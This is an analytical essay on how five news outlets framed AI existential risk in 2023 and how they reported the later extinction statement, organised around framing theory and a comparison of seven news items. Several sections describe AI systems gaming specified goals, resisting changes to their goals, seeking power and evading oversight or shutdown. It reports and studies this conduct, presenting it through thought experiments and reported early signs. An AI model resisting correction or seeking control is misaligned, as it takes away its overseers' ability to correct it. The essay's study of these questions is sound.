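# How CNN, CNBC, The Economist, Time and Fox News presented AI existential risk, and whether trust in the outlet changes the effect

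## The argument about AI and extinction, and what it means to frame it

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that advanced AI systems could cause human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future. Philosophers and computer scientists had written about it for years, mostly for one another, before it became a subject of general news in 2023. CNN, CNBC, The Economist, Time and Fox News have all covered it since then, in opinion articles, interviews, explainer videos and clips of press briefings, with different speakers and different emphasis. Determining whether the outlet affected what audiences believed requires first establishing whether they heard the same thing, and writing out the argument helps with that.

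### The premises

The argument concerns loss of control: a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that pursues aims they did not intend. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a synthesis of the scientific evidence by an international group of experts, has a strict definition, under which there must also be "no clear path to regaining control". A chatbot that ignores an instruction until its developer repairs it falls well short of that. In numbered form the argument runs:

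1. AI systems may come to exceed human ability across a wide range of tasks.
2. The aims these systems pursue may differ from ours.
3. A system that is more capable than people and has other aims is hard to stop.
4. So a catastrophe, up to and including human extinction, is possible.

In a 2023 blog post, *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio defended a version of this argument as a series of hypotheses and claims, and replied to objections. He reasoned that human brains are biological machines, so nothing in principle prevents a computer from learning as well as a person does. Such a computer would then surpass people, because it can copy itself onto other machines, pool what the copies learn and read far more than any human could.

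The premise about differing aims had the firmest experimental support in Rose Hadshar's *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023). She found strong evidence of specification gaming, in which a system satisfies the literal wording of its goal but not the intent. OpenAI trained an agent to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for hitting targets along the course. The agent collected the maximum number of points by going round in a circle, crashing and catching fire, instead of heading for the finish. In 2019, a healthcare screening system did real harm in a similar way. It used the predicted cost of care to measure illness, and because less money is spent on Black patients' care, it rated them as less sick than White patients even when they had more chronic disease. None of the cases Hadshar found was catastrophic, and she left open whether the problem would ever become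 severe enough to threaten humanity.

Evidence was thinner for the claim that a capable system with other aims would be hard to stop. The reasoning is that control over one's surroundings helps with almost any goal, so a system might acquire power as a means to its other goals. Hadshar found that the case rested mostly on conceptual arguments; in 2023 there was no public example of an AI system with misaligned goals seeking power. By February 2026, according to the law blog Inside Privacy, that year's edition of the international report had noted possible early signs in current systems of behaviour such as evading oversight or resisting shutdown. Computer Weekly reported that the same edition concluded that systems could not yet cause a loss of control, and that there was not enough evidence to determine when or how they might.

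The argument fails if either the premise about aims or the premise about control is false. A two-by-two table in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows this, with aligned and misaligned systems along one side and control and loss of control along the other. People can modify a misaligned system that they still control, and an aligned system beyond their control would go on acting in their interest. The worst case therefore requires both misalignment and loss of control.

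Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, disputes the argument's step about control. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) used a set of language models to extract the premises behind opinions voiced on Lex Fridman's interview podcast. LeCun expected countermeasures to keep pace. Personal AI assistants would screen out manipulative AI as a spam filter screens out junk mail, and breakthroughs would spread too quickly for anyone to hold a lasting lead. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, compared permanent control of a superintelligent system to a perpetual motion machine. He argued that engineers could guarantee it only by writing the most complex software ever made without a single bug and keeping it bug-free for a century or more. Both men regard extinction as unacceptable and agree about the current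 state of the technology, but they disagree about forecasts and about cause and effect. A reporter cannot settle such a dispute by checking a fact, which may be one reason so much coverage consists of who said what.

The conclusion is also weaker than it sounds on television. It asserts that AI could end humanity, and the claim that AI will end humanity would need different premises. Bengio conceded to his critics that harm is possible but not certain. Among the experts surveyed in the *International AI Safety Report*, some find loss of control implausible, some find it likely, and others give it a modest probability but worry because of the stakes.

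### Misuse, present harms and the call for a pause

News items often present the extinction argument alongside related claims that do not depend on it. The most closely related claim concerns misuse, in which the system does what its user wants but the user intends harm, as when a criminal gets help with a cyberattack or a weapon. The British government treated misuse and loss of control as separate risks when it planned its 2023 AI Safety Summit. The 2026 international report also separates them, according to a summary by IISD, a sustainable-development institute, with malicious use in its own category and loss of control listed under malfunctions.

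In practice, it is hard to separate the misuse of AI from the loss of control over it. Bengio thought the fastest route to an uncontrollable AI would be for someone to build one deliberately to kill people. When the BBC asked Hinton to explain his remarks about bad actors, he described a leader like Vladimir Putin giving robots the ability to set their own sub-goals, which might come to include getting more power. In both scenarios, a human misuses the technology and then nobody controls it. An editor with room for one sentence can cut either half, so the audience may hear only about the malicious person or only about the uncontrolled machine.

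Present harms such as bias and disinformation are less closely related to the extinction argument. Someone can accept every published finding about biased algorithms and still doubt that AI will ever surpass people, or the reverse. Bengio described a general consensus on the need to regulate AI against discrimination and disinformation, but "profound disagreements" among scientists about loss of control. Koçak and colleagues note that some critics call talk of extinction a diversion from more immediate harms. This criticism concerns priorities and does not dispute the argument's premises.

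Recommending a pause in AI development assumes that a halt is feasible, that rivals would observe it, and that the time would be well spent. In the spring of 2023, some prominent people accepted the argument that AI could cause extinction but opposed a pause. Others supported a pause though they had little interest in that argument.

### How the argument reached general news in spring 2023

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and a stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023. The pause letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), was dated 22 March. Staff at the institute, a think tank concerned with extreme risks from technology, wrote it in consultation with Bengio, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and others. They asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked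 governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, which outside auditors would oversee. Other AI research could continue.

The letter gives a mixture of reasons. One paragraph contains questions about whether machines should flood the public with propaganda, whether people should automate away all the jobs, and whether to develop nonhuman minds that might replace us, followed by "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?" The first footnote is just as broad, listing Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* alongside a well-known paper on the harms of large language models. The letter does not spell out the premise that a system's aims may differ from ours, and the word "aligned" appears only once, in a list of desirable qualities. A newspaper could therefore have quoted the letter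 correctly whether it reported a warning about jobs and fake news or one about the end of human control.

Fortune (2023) reported on the open letter on 29 March, when it had more than 1,100 signatories, led by Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Two days later, in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the Future of Life Institute's staff described intense media coverage, affirmed that present harms were "also deeply concerning" and admitted that pranksters or people with worse motives had added false names to the list before launch. Russell defended the letter in The Guardian on 2 April, according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *AI has much to offer humanity* (2023). By 5 May the institute had counted 27,565 signatures.

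Not everyone counted in that number accepted the argument about extinction. Struckman and Kupiec (2023), in *Why They're Worried*, wrote to 143 people, mostly early signatories, heard from 37 and interviewed 21 of them. Almost none had signed with much hope of an actual pause, and most did not endorse the apocalyptic scenario. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" but signed because he saw value in technology leaders saying publicly that AI was too important to leave to the free market. The sample is small and consists of those who chose to answer, so its proportions are weak evidence about signatories in general. The interviews do show that people signed for many different reasons, including some that had nothing to do with extinction.

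By contrast, Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, had not signed the letter. At the start of May he announced that he had left Google and spoke to The New York Times and the BBC about the dangers. In the BBC's *AI 'godfather' Geoffrey Hinton warns of dangers as he quits Google*, he said that chatbots were not yet more intelligent than people but might soon be. His reason was much the same as Bengio's. Digital copies of one model can learn separately and share their knowledge at once, as if whatever one person learned, ten thousand people automatically knew. Yet he did not want development to stop, because he expected many more benefits than risks in the shorter term and thought that China would take a big lead if Americans stopped.

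Editors treated Hinton's resignation from Google in different ways. The Independent's headline, *AI 'godfather' warns of 'existential risk' of robotic intelligence after quitting Google*, makes the largest claim. The Christian Science Monitor's *Heed the warning signs Godfather of AI cautions misuse of AI* presents the warning as one about misuse. DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023) opens with the need for scientists to be sure they can control AI, then turns to convincing hoaxes. South China Morning Post's *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton quits Google to warn the world*, an Agence France-Presse report, has a summary about jobs and misinformation. The summary also credits Hinton with the phrase "profound risks to society and humanity", which appears word for word in the first sentence of the pause letter. Hinton may have repeated the phrase, but either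 way readers saw the letter's language attributed to a man who opposed its main request.

### Frames

Each of those headlines frames the issue, though researchers use the word "framing" in several ways. The standard definition in the study of news comes from *Framing* (1993), by the American political communication scholar Robert Entman. To frame, he wrote, is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient", that is, more noticeable, meaningful or memorable. A frame can do up to four things: define a problem, identify its cause, pass moral judgement and propose a remedy. In Entman's example, American foreign news during the cold war treated a civil war abroad as the problem, blamed communist rebels for it, condemned their atheistic aggression and proposed American support for the other side.

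The pause letter fits the scheme closely. It described the problem as a race to build systems that nobody can understand or reliably control, and the cause as competition between laboratories. Its moral judgement was that "unelected tech leaders" must not make such decisions alone, and its remedy was the pause. Another writer could keep the numbered premises and change nearly all of this. They could, for instance, trace the danger to an unsolved technical problem, blame nobody and ask for more research money.

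A frame's omissions matter as much as its contents. Entman observed that before the Gulf War, American news coverage presented a choice between war now and sanctions with war later, and hardly mentioned negotiation. He also distinguished between scattering a few opposing facts through a story and giving the audience a second interpretation of equal prominence. By that standard, one sceptical sentence near the end of an article about extinction does not change the frame.

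Entman also warned that a frame in a text does not guarantee any influence on the audience, because people interpret what they read through ideas they already have. Druckman (2001) calls the words, images and style of presentation that a speaker uses "frames in communication". Researchers can find these frames in an article or broadcast, but learning how viewers interpreted them requires asking the viewers.

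Brugman (2025), in *Equivalence and emphasis frames*, separates two types of frame that the general definition covers. Equivalence frames express the same facts in other words. The classic demonstration is by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When the description counted lives saved, 72 percent chose the programme that would save 200 for certain. When it counted deaths, only 22 percent chose the identical programme, under which 400 would die. An invented pair of sentences about AI would be:

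> Ninety of the hundred researchers expect people to keep control of advanced AI.
>
> Ten of the hundred researchers do not expect people to keep control of advanced AI.

Emphasis frames stress different facts about the same issue. Again with invented sentences:

> The scientist who resigned fears that future AI could escape human control.
>
> The scientist who resigned fears that AI will fill the internet with convincing fakes.

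Both sentences in the second pair can be true of the same interview, but neither implies the other. Nearly all the differences between news outlets are of this kind, and most of the experimental research studies this kind of difference too. Brugman and a colleague reviewed framing experiments in political communication and found that about nine in ten of the frames were emphasis frames.

Some scholars would prefer to drop emphasis frames from framing research. They argue that when two versions of a story contain different information, audiences may respond differently because they learned different things, not because of the framing. Defenders reply that politicians and journalists communicate by choosing what to stress, so experiments restricted to logically identical sentences would miss most of this communication. They add that even equivalent statements can hint at the speaker's opinion,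 since someone who reports that two-thirds of voters support a policy probably likes it better than someone who reports that a third oppose it. The defenders have the better case for studying news, but the complaint still fully applies to comparisons between outlets, because an audience that heard about extinction received different information from one that heard about fakes.

### When two news items make the same argument

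A comparison of outlets needs a rule for what counts as the same message. Two items present the same argument only if their premises, conclusion and recommendation all match. Any other difference is one of frame, format, speaker or outlet. If two channels broadcast the same minute of an interview under different captions, the argument and speaker are the same, but the frame and outlet differ. Hinton's BBC interview and the pause letter warned of many of the same dangers, but they present different arguments because Hinton advised against stopping AI development.

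Entman's definition counts a proposed remedy as part of the frame, but under the test, changing the remedy makes a different argument. The test's stricter treatment is safer here because viewers may accept that AI is dangerous but reject a moratorium, so a study that varied both the outlet and the remedy could not show which had influenced the audience.

Missing premises cause more trouble, because people rarely state their whole case even in a long conversation. In the podcast interviews that Koçak and colleagues analysed, 76 percent of conclusions rested on at least one premise that the speaker never voiced, and about a third of all causal premises went unspoken. The researchers filled the gaps by assuming that each speaker meant to be coherent, which is reasonable for an hour with an expert but risky for a forty-second clip. A viewer who hears only that AI might kill everyone may imagine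 a malicious robot when the speaker had in mind a badly specified goal. For news items, it is better to count only the premises stated or plainly implied in the item, even if that leaves a conclusion with none.

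## What the five outlets said in spring 2023

In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory, which works to raise public awareness of extinction risks, surveyed 350 adults in the United States about seven news items on AI. Time and Fox News had each published two of the items, and CNN, CNBC and The Economist one each. A separate group of 50 people answered questions before and after seeing each item. The Observatory wanted to know how much each item changed its audience's views, and whether trust in the outlet affected the change. The answers depend in part on the content of the items, which differed a great deal.

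This comparison uses short names for the three premises of the extinction argument: "capability" (AI may surpass people), "aims" (its aims may differ from ours) and "control" (it would be hard to stop).

### Russell on CNN and Marcus on CNBC

CNN titled its clip *Stuart Russell on why A.I. experiments must be paused*. The clip almost certainly comes from CNN's Saturday programme *Smerconish* (2023), on which Michael Smerconish interviewed Russell on 1 April. The speaker and subject match, though the clip may be shorter than the broadcast. The interview aired between segments on Donald Trump's indictment and the police response to a school shooting. Smerconish opened with a line from *Jurassic Park* about scientists too preoccupied with whether they could do something to ask whether they should. He then asked Russell what had alarmed him most, and offered two examples of harm from existing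 chatbots. One had urged a New York Times reporter to leave his wife, and someone in Belgium had apparently taken their own life with a chatbot's encouragement.

Russell instead began with how capable these systems are and how little anyone knows about how they work inside. Microsoft had claimed that GPT-4 showed "sparks" of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Russell defined as AI more intelligent than people along every dimension. He had asked Microsoft whether the system had goals of its own, and the company replied that it did not know.

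Russell stated the premise about aims only because Smerconish asked whether an AI would need an evil purpose for these fears to come true. He said it would not. Almost any purpose would cause problems, even fetching a cup of coffee or making paper clips, if a system took it literally and pursued it to the end, because taking over the Earth's resources would help it succeed. He called this the misalignment problem. If a misaligned system is also more intelligent than people, he said, its aims prevail over theirs. In a few sentences on live television, he gave all three premises and explained why a harmless-sounding goal could lead to a struggle for control.

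He did not say that everyone would die, though a viewer could reasonably infer it from the idea of a machine that takes all the Earth's resources. The closest he came to saying it was to remark that Xi Jinping had spoken of AI as an existential threat to humanity in the long run.

Russell's recommendation also differed from the six-month halt to training proposed in the pause letter, which he had signed. He asked that anyone planning to deploy a more powerful system first satisfy experts that it posed no undue risk, and this requirement had no end date. The two requests are compatible, but a company could meet one without the other, for instance by training a new model during the six months and releasing it only after satisfying the experts.

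Nobody on the programme argued the other side, but Smerconish raised two objections. He asked what would happen if Russia and China carried on regardless. Russell answered that Chinese policy on AI was already strict and that no country gains from a system it cannot control, just as everyone lost when the Chernobyl reactor exploded. Smerconish also raised a viewer's suggestion to keep AI out of banking, trading and medicine instead of a pause. Russell thought this would certainly not be enough, and mentioned people who had come to harm after turning to chatbots for psychological help.

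Some of Russell's evidence was weak. He thought the chatbot's pages of badgering in the New York Times conversation looked like the pursuit of an internal purpose. But a program trained on human writing can keep declaring love without having any lasting goal, and Russell had just said that nobody knew whether GPT-4 had goals. He was more careful at the end of the interview with Smerconish, when he said that existing systems probably did not threaten human control directly, because they could not form and carry out complex long-term plans. He added that there were no guarantees about future systems. These remarks came so late that anyone trimming the broadcast for the web might well have cut them.

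There appears to be no public transcript of CNBC's interview with Gary Marcus, which the speakers' agency Stern Strategy Group lists as *Here's why A.I. needs a six-month pause: NYU Professor Gary Marcus*. The title gives his recommendation but not his reasons, and his other appearances are a poor guide to them. In Marketplace's *Without AI regulation, the information apocalypse looms, expert says* (2023), from 5 April, he objected to connecting unreliable systems to everything from cars to nuclear infrastructure, which would be dangerous even if AI never surpassed people. By June, according to The Star's *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus* (2023), he thought that the existential threats might currently be exaggerated. If he argued along those lines on CNBC, its viewers heard a case for a pause that did not depend on the risk of extinction.

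### Two opinion articles in Time

*Why Uncontrollable AI Looks More Likely Than Ever* (Barten and Yampolskiy, 2023) appeared in Time on 27 February 2023, a month before the pause letter became news. It presented the argument almost in the order of its premises. Co-author Otto Barten directs the Existential Risk Observatory, which included the article among the seven items in its survey.

They began with Bing Chat, the Microsoft chatbot that had threatened users and declared its love for them, and with worries about jobs and student essays. Then they turned to AGI, which they defined as AI able to perform any cognitive task at human level. AI research is one such task, so an AGI could improve AI, and the improved AI could improve it again, in a loop with "no known theoretical limits". They thus gave both the capability premise and a mechanism for it.

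On control, they argued that nobody knows how to change a self-improving system's goal once it has one. They expected the system to resist, because changing its goal would interfere with achieving the current one. They added that self-improvement and resources help with almost any goal, an idea known as instrumental convergence. The system might influence people through social networks, earn money or hack into other machines.

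Barten and Yampolskiy's main example of differing aims is a vaccine. Someone asks an AI to create a universal vaccine against a virus like the one that causes COVID-19. The AI works out that the virus mutates in human bodies, so fewer humans would mean fewer mutations and an easier job. It therefore designs a vaccine that also makes people infertile or raises their death rate. It has no ill will and does what the request literally asked for. The example illustrates a badly specified goal clearly enough, but it leaves a gap in the route to catastrophe, because Barten and Yampolskiy did not explain how a lethal vaccine would get through clinical trials before reaching the public.

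They presented their conclusion as a serious possibility. They reported that nearly half of 731 researchers surveyed by the research group AI Impacts saw at least a 10 percent chance that human-level AI would lead to an extremely negative outcome. They also doubted that technical work would solve the problem, because research suggested a trade-off between how capable an AI is and how well it can be controlled, and because even an AI that followed human values would raise the question of whose values to follow. Their recommendations were mild and did not include a pause. They wanted companies to put more people on the problem than the hundred or so then working on it, experts to look urgently at technical safety and international regulation, AI researchers to keep the public informed, and everyone else to read up on the subject.

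Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Only Way to Deal With the Threat From AI? Shut It Down* appeared in Time on 29 March. Yudkowsky, a decision theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, thought that the pause letter understated the danger. He started from the same premises as the February article but asserted them more strongly. He argued that nobody knows how to make an AI care about people, and that a superhuman AI that does not care about them will use the matter they are made of for something else. He also argued that people would lose a conflict with such a system.

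He also argued that making superhuman AI safe could very reasonably take at least half as long as the 60-plus years it took to get from the first idea of AI to the capabilities of 2023. That is roughly 30 years, and the letter asked for six months. He added that engineers could not proceed by trial and error as they do in other fields, because the first serious failure would kill everyone who might have learned from it. The 30-year figure is a guess by analogy, since the time needed to make a technology safe has no obvious connection to the time it took to invent. The argument about trial and error is stronger, though it depends on the first failure killing everyone.

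Yudkowsky proposed far more drastic measures than Barten and Yampolskiy. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. He also wanted governments to track every specialised chip sold and to limit the computing power anyone could use to train a system, lowering that limit over time. If a country outside the agreement built a large computing cluster, he wrote, other governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He wanted allied nuclear powers to accept some risk of nuclear exchange if that was necessary to prevent large training runs.

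*Pausing AI developments isn't enough*, a discussion of the article on the Effective Altruism Forum, contains some early reactions. One participant had sent the article to four friends who did not work on AI. One friend favoured slowing development drastically, in deference to the experts, but found it hard to understand why an AI would want to kill everyone. Another agreed that safeguards made sense but found the article overwrought and noticed missing links in the argument. Four friends are weak evidence, but the first friend had trouble with the premise about an AI's aims, which Yudkowsky covered in a few lines and Russell had used examples about coffee and paper clips to explain.

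Time published two opinion articles within 30 days that shared most of their premises but made quite different recommendations. Any difference in how they affected readers could not be due to the magazine's name.

### "Literally everyone on Earth will die"

One sentence of Yudkowsky's reached the White House the next day. In it, he wrote that many researchers, including him, expect that "the most likely result" of building a superhumanly smart AI, under anything like current circumstances, is that "literally everyone on Earth will die". He added that he meant this was the obvious outcome, not a remote chance.

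On Thursday 30 March 2023, Peter Doocy, Fox News's White House correspondent, read out the end of that sentence at a press briefing by Karine Jean-Pierre, President Biden's press secretary. Mediaite's *Fox's Peter Doocy Cracks Up Briefing Room* quotes the exchange word for word but wrongly puts it on a Friday. Roll Call's *Press Briefing* (2023) gives the correct date. Jean-Pierre opened with the detention of an American reporter in Russia and a school shooting in Nashville, and questions about AI took up a small part of the roughly 56-minute briefing.

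According to Mediaite, Doocy told Jean-Pierre that an expert from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute believed that without an indefinite pause on AI development, "literally everyone on earth will die". The room laughed, and laughed again when he asked whether she agreed that this did not sound good. Jean-Pierre remarked on his delivery. He asked, "It sounds crazy, but is it?", and she said that there was a comprehensive process in place. He then asked whether the president was worried that AI could become self-aware. She repeated that there was a process, said that the administration took the matter very seriously, and thanked him for the drama.

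Doocy repeated Yudkowsky's words but changed or dropped most of what surrounded them. He replaced "many researchers" with one unnamed expert and left out "most likely." He also changed the condition under which people would die, from somebody building a superhuman AI under something like present circumstances to there being no indefinite pause. Doocy's claim is stronger, because even without a pause, people might fail to build such a system or might first find a way to make it safe. But Yudkowsky ended his article by declaring that everyone would die if development went ahead, so Doocy overstated the sentence he was repeating but not the article as a whole.

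Leaving out the reasons matters more. A reader of Time who doubted the conclusion could ask whether a superhuman system really would be indifferent to people, or whether engineers really would get only one attempt. Someone watching the briefing could examine only the claim and the expert's affiliation. If they wondered why an AI would kill anyone, they had to make up a reason, and the last question suggested a bad one, self-awareness. That is not part of the argument, and Yudkowsky had explicitly separated the danger from the question of whether AI could be conscious. On CNN two days later, Smerconish raised a similar idea from the films, the evil machine, and Russell corrected him at once, but nobody at the White House lectern had the job or the knowledge to correct Doocy.

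Doocy also put the claim to an official who had to respond, which the article could not do. Yudkowsky had addressed governments in general, whereas Doocy publicly asked a specific government whether it was worried. "It sounds crazy, but is it?" was a fair question that acknowledged how the claim would strike most people without dismissing it.

Jean-Pierre referred Doocy to the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles that the administration had published in October 2022, but did not say whether the White House thought extinction possible. Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development* lists the blueprint's five headings: safe and effective systems, algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and human alternatives. Only the first comes near the subject of Doocy's question, and the others concern present harms. Her reply contained no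 counterargument, so the exchange gave viewers no reason to doubt the claim other than the behaviour of the people in the room.

It is unclear why the reporters laughed. The first burst followed directly on the quotation, before Doocy had made any joke, so they may have been laughing at the claim, at his deadpan delivery or out of nerves. The second followed an obvious understatement. Either way, laughing at the warning is a judgement on it, made without any argument, and Entman counts such judgements as part of a frame. The laughter could suggest to viewers that sensible people do not take such warnings seriously, or it could alarm them. In *Pausing AI developments isn't enough*, one participant compared the clip to *Don't Look Up*, the film in which officials shrug off an approaching comet, and evidently saw the laughter as complacency. Viewers who already found the claim plausible probably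 reacted the same way, and viewers new to it probably sided with the reporters, but this is conjecture.

Fox News also published an article with the clip, which included some of what the briefing had left out. It named Yudkowsky, quoted his full sentence, including "most likely", and explained that he considered six months too short. The reporters had also asked the National Security Council for comment, without a response after more than 24 hours, and had spoken to one senator from each party about oversight of AI. The article still did not explain why an AI would kill anyone. The Existential Risk Observatory listed the item in its survey as a video, so participants presumably saw the clip without the article.

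### The Economist's explainer and Fox News's report on Hinton

The Economist's item was *How to stop AI going rogue* (2023), an explanatory video that runs five minutes and thirteen seconds and is presented by Arjun Ramani, the magazine's global business and economics correspondent, according to a library record. No transcript seems to be public. The official summary says that AI is progressing so rapidly that nobody can tell what it may turn out to do, that its potential benefits and dangers are both very large, and that Ramani sets out the ways it could end badly. The title implies a remedy, and the word "rogue" suggests a machine acting against its makers' wishes, but the record does not show which remedy Ramani discussed or whether he explained how an AI's aims could differ from ours.

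The gaps in what we know about The Economist's video should not be filled from its editorial line, nor should that line be inferred from the video. *How generative models could go wrong* (2023), a repost of an unsigned editorial from the 22 April issue, called a pause an over-reaction and unenforceable. It granted that extinction scenarios "should not be dismissed", but objected that they involve a great deal of guesswork and often assume that a future AI will have unlimited access to energy, money and computing power, which people could deny to a rogue system. It argued for regulation for more mundane reasons, such as bias, privacy and intellectual property. A longer report in the same issue nevertheless explained the premise about aims with some care, using Goethe's sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom to fetch water and cannot make it stop, and Nick Bostrom's imaginary machine that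 covers the Earth in paperclip factories.

The editorial also cited a 2022 survey by AI Impacts, apparently the same one that Barten and Yampolskiy had cited in Time in February. They wrote that nearly half of the researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of a very bad outcome. The Economist put that share at 48 percent, and added that the median answer was 5 percent and that a quarter of the researchers put the risk at zero. These figures are consistent, but someone who read only the Time article would probably have guessed a median above 5 percent and would not have known that a quarter of the researchers saw no risk.

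Fox News's article on Geoffrey Hinton reported on an interview he gave CBS News in late March, while he still worked at Google. A syndicated copy, RICentral's *Artificial intelligence 'godfather' on AI possibly wiping out humanity*, quotes him as saying it was "not inconceivable" that AI would wipe out humanity. The article includes a version of the capability premise, since Hinton had come to expect general purpose AI within 20 years and thought computers might eventually have ideas for improving themselves. He said people would have to think hard about control, but the article doesn't explain why an AI would do anything its makers did not want. His advice was to start thinking about such issues now, even though the worst would not happen in the next year or two.

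Fox's quotation ends at "That's all I'll say", but Hinton kept talking in the CBS interview. He said that sensible people would try to develop AI so that it did not wipe out humanity, but that he worried about a political system in which everybody needed to be sensible. Shortly before, he had said that Vladimir Putin would use autonomous lethal weapons straight away if he had them. The interviewer had asked for a number and told Hinton he could laugh the question off, and Hinton had begun by joking that the chance was somewhere between 0 and 100 percent. In that context, the remark sounds more like a worry about governments and less like a forecast about machines. The Fox article left out both the politics and the joke, so its readers could not tell.

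The article also confusingly defines general purpose AI as AI with several purposes, such as speech recognition, answering questions and translation. By that definition, Hinton would have been predicting that a kind of software millions of people already used would arrive within the next 20 years. A later paragraph defines artificial general intelligence more usefully, as the potential ability to learn any mental task that a human can do, but does not connect it with his prediction. On CNN, Russell had set a higher threshold for AGI, describing it as AI that beats people in every respect, while Barten and Yampolskiy had set theirs at human level. A person who watched or read all three items would have met three thresholds for what sounded like one event.

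### The seven items compared

The table sets out what each item contained. "Undocumented" means that no public transcript or reliable description shows the point either way.

| Item | Format and speaker | Premises given | Premises left out | Conclusion | Recommendation | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN, 1 April | Interview with Russell | Capability, aims, control | None | A misaligned AI could take over the Earth's resources | Pause; show that new systems are safe before release | Host raises two objections, which Russell answers |
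| CNBC | Interview with Marcus | Undocumented | Undocumented | Undocumented | Six-month pause | Undocumented |
| The Economist | Explainer video presented by Ramani | Rapid progress, unknown capability | Undocumented | Huge risks alongside huge opportunities | Undocumented | Undocumented |
| Time, 27 February | Opinion article by Barten and Yampolskiy | Capability, aims, control | None | Existential catastrophe is a serious possibility | More safety research, regulation, public information | None |
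| Time, 29 March | Opinion article by Yudkowsky | Capability, aims, control, only one attempt | None | Everyone will most likely die | Indefinite worldwide halt, enforced by airstrike if necessary | None |
| Fox News, late March | News report on Hinton's CBS interview | Capability; control as an open problem | Aims | Extinction is "not inconceivable" | Think about it now | None |
| Fox News, 30 March | Press-briefing clip with Doocy and Jean-Pierre | None | Capability, aims, control | Everyone will die without a pause | Indefinite pause, as an expert's demand | Jean-Pierre says that a process is under way |

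The seven items form 21 pairs, and on what is documented, 14 of these differ in premises, conclusion or recommendation. Ten of the 14 are among the five items whose content is known. The other four involve CNBC, whose guest supported a six-month pause. That is more than Barten and Yampolskiy or Hinton asked for, and less than Yudkowsky demanded, both in Time and as relayed by Doocy at the White House. The remaining seven pairs are undecided. Six involve The Economist's video, and the seventh is CNN with CNBC, whose guests both supported a pause, but Marcus's reasons are missing.

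Russell's interview and the February article in Time have the most similar reasoning. Both contain all three premises and use an example of a harmless request that goes wrong, and neither predicts that everyone will die, but they differ on what to do. Yudkowsky's article and the Doocy clip have the most similar wording, and they share a conclusion and the core of a recommendation. The clip leaves out the premises, though, so a survey that finds a difference between these two items has compared an argument with a conclusion given without its reasons.

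Much of the variation follows from format. In an interview, the host's questions set the order in which the guest gives reasons. A good question can draw out a premise the guest might have skipped, but the host can also run out of time. Writers of opinion articles choose the order themselves and have room for each step, but no one interrupts them with a question like the one about the clinical trials. Fox News's reporter had less room than either and had to build an article from fragments of another network's interview. The spokeswoman's job at the briefing was to describe the administration's position, and she would have gone beyond that by giving an opinion on whether the claim was true.

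The Economist's video was presented by a member of its own staff, Ramani, so participants who trusted the magazine could extend that trust directly to him. Russell, Marcus and Yudkowsky were guests or contributors, so participants had to judge them separately from the outlets that featured them. In the Fox clip, the outlet's own correspondent delivered the warning but attributed it to an unnamed expert and wondered aloud whether it was crazy.

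## How newsrooms reported warnings whose wording was fixed

The seven items from spring 2023 made different arguments, so it is hard to tell what each newsroom added. Public statements are easier to compare because every reporter starts from the same text. Three of them span the period: a one-sentence statement on extinction from May 2023, a call to prohibit superintelligence from October 2025, and a September 2026 essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Only the first allows a real comparison among the outlets. No report from any of the five was available for the 2025 statement, and searches found no reports of the essay by CNN, CNBC, Time or Fox News. The searches did not cover The Economist for any of the three. These gaps in the evidence do not show that the outlets ignored the statements.

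### One sentence on extinction

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a 22-word statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside ..."

The sentence assumes there is a risk of extinction worth reducing, without giving any premises of the argument for it or estimating its size. It recommends only that reducing the risk be a priority, so it could be signed both by people who wanted a moratorium and by people who wanted more money for safety research but no moratorium. Reporters who wanted to explain why AI might kill everyone, or what anyone should do about it, had to use other sources.

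The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) gave newsrooms a ready-made headline, in which "Top AI Scientists" warned of a risk "on Scale with Nuclear War". It first presented the signatories as distinguished scientists, naming Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and then listed the heads of the major laboratories, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. It also described a "historic coalition" that included philosophers, legal scholars, economists and physicists. If two news reports resemble each other, the press release may be the reason, so the places where reporters departed from it are better evidence of their own choices.

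Newsrooms departed most clearly from the press release in describing who gave the warning. The table compares only news reports, with the press release as a baseline. It includes Fox Business, a sister channel of Fox News with its own website, because its report is better documented than the Fox News report.

| Source | The danger, as the headline put it | Who gives the warning in the headline | Who comes first in the text |
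|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety (press release) | "on Scale with Nuclear War" | "Top AI Scientists" | Hinton and Bengio |
| CNN | "'extinction' risk" | "AI industry and researchers" | AI industry leaders, with Altman the first person named |
| CNBC | "on par with nuclear war" | Altman "and other tech leaders" | "industry experts and tech leaders" |
| Time | "as Risky as Pandemics and Nuclear War" | "Top CEOs" | The chief executives of the leading AI companies |
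| Fox Business | "'risk of extinction from AI'" | "industry leaders" | Technology industry leaders, then scientists and professors |
| Fox News | "could lead to 'extinction'" | "Experts" | Undocumented |

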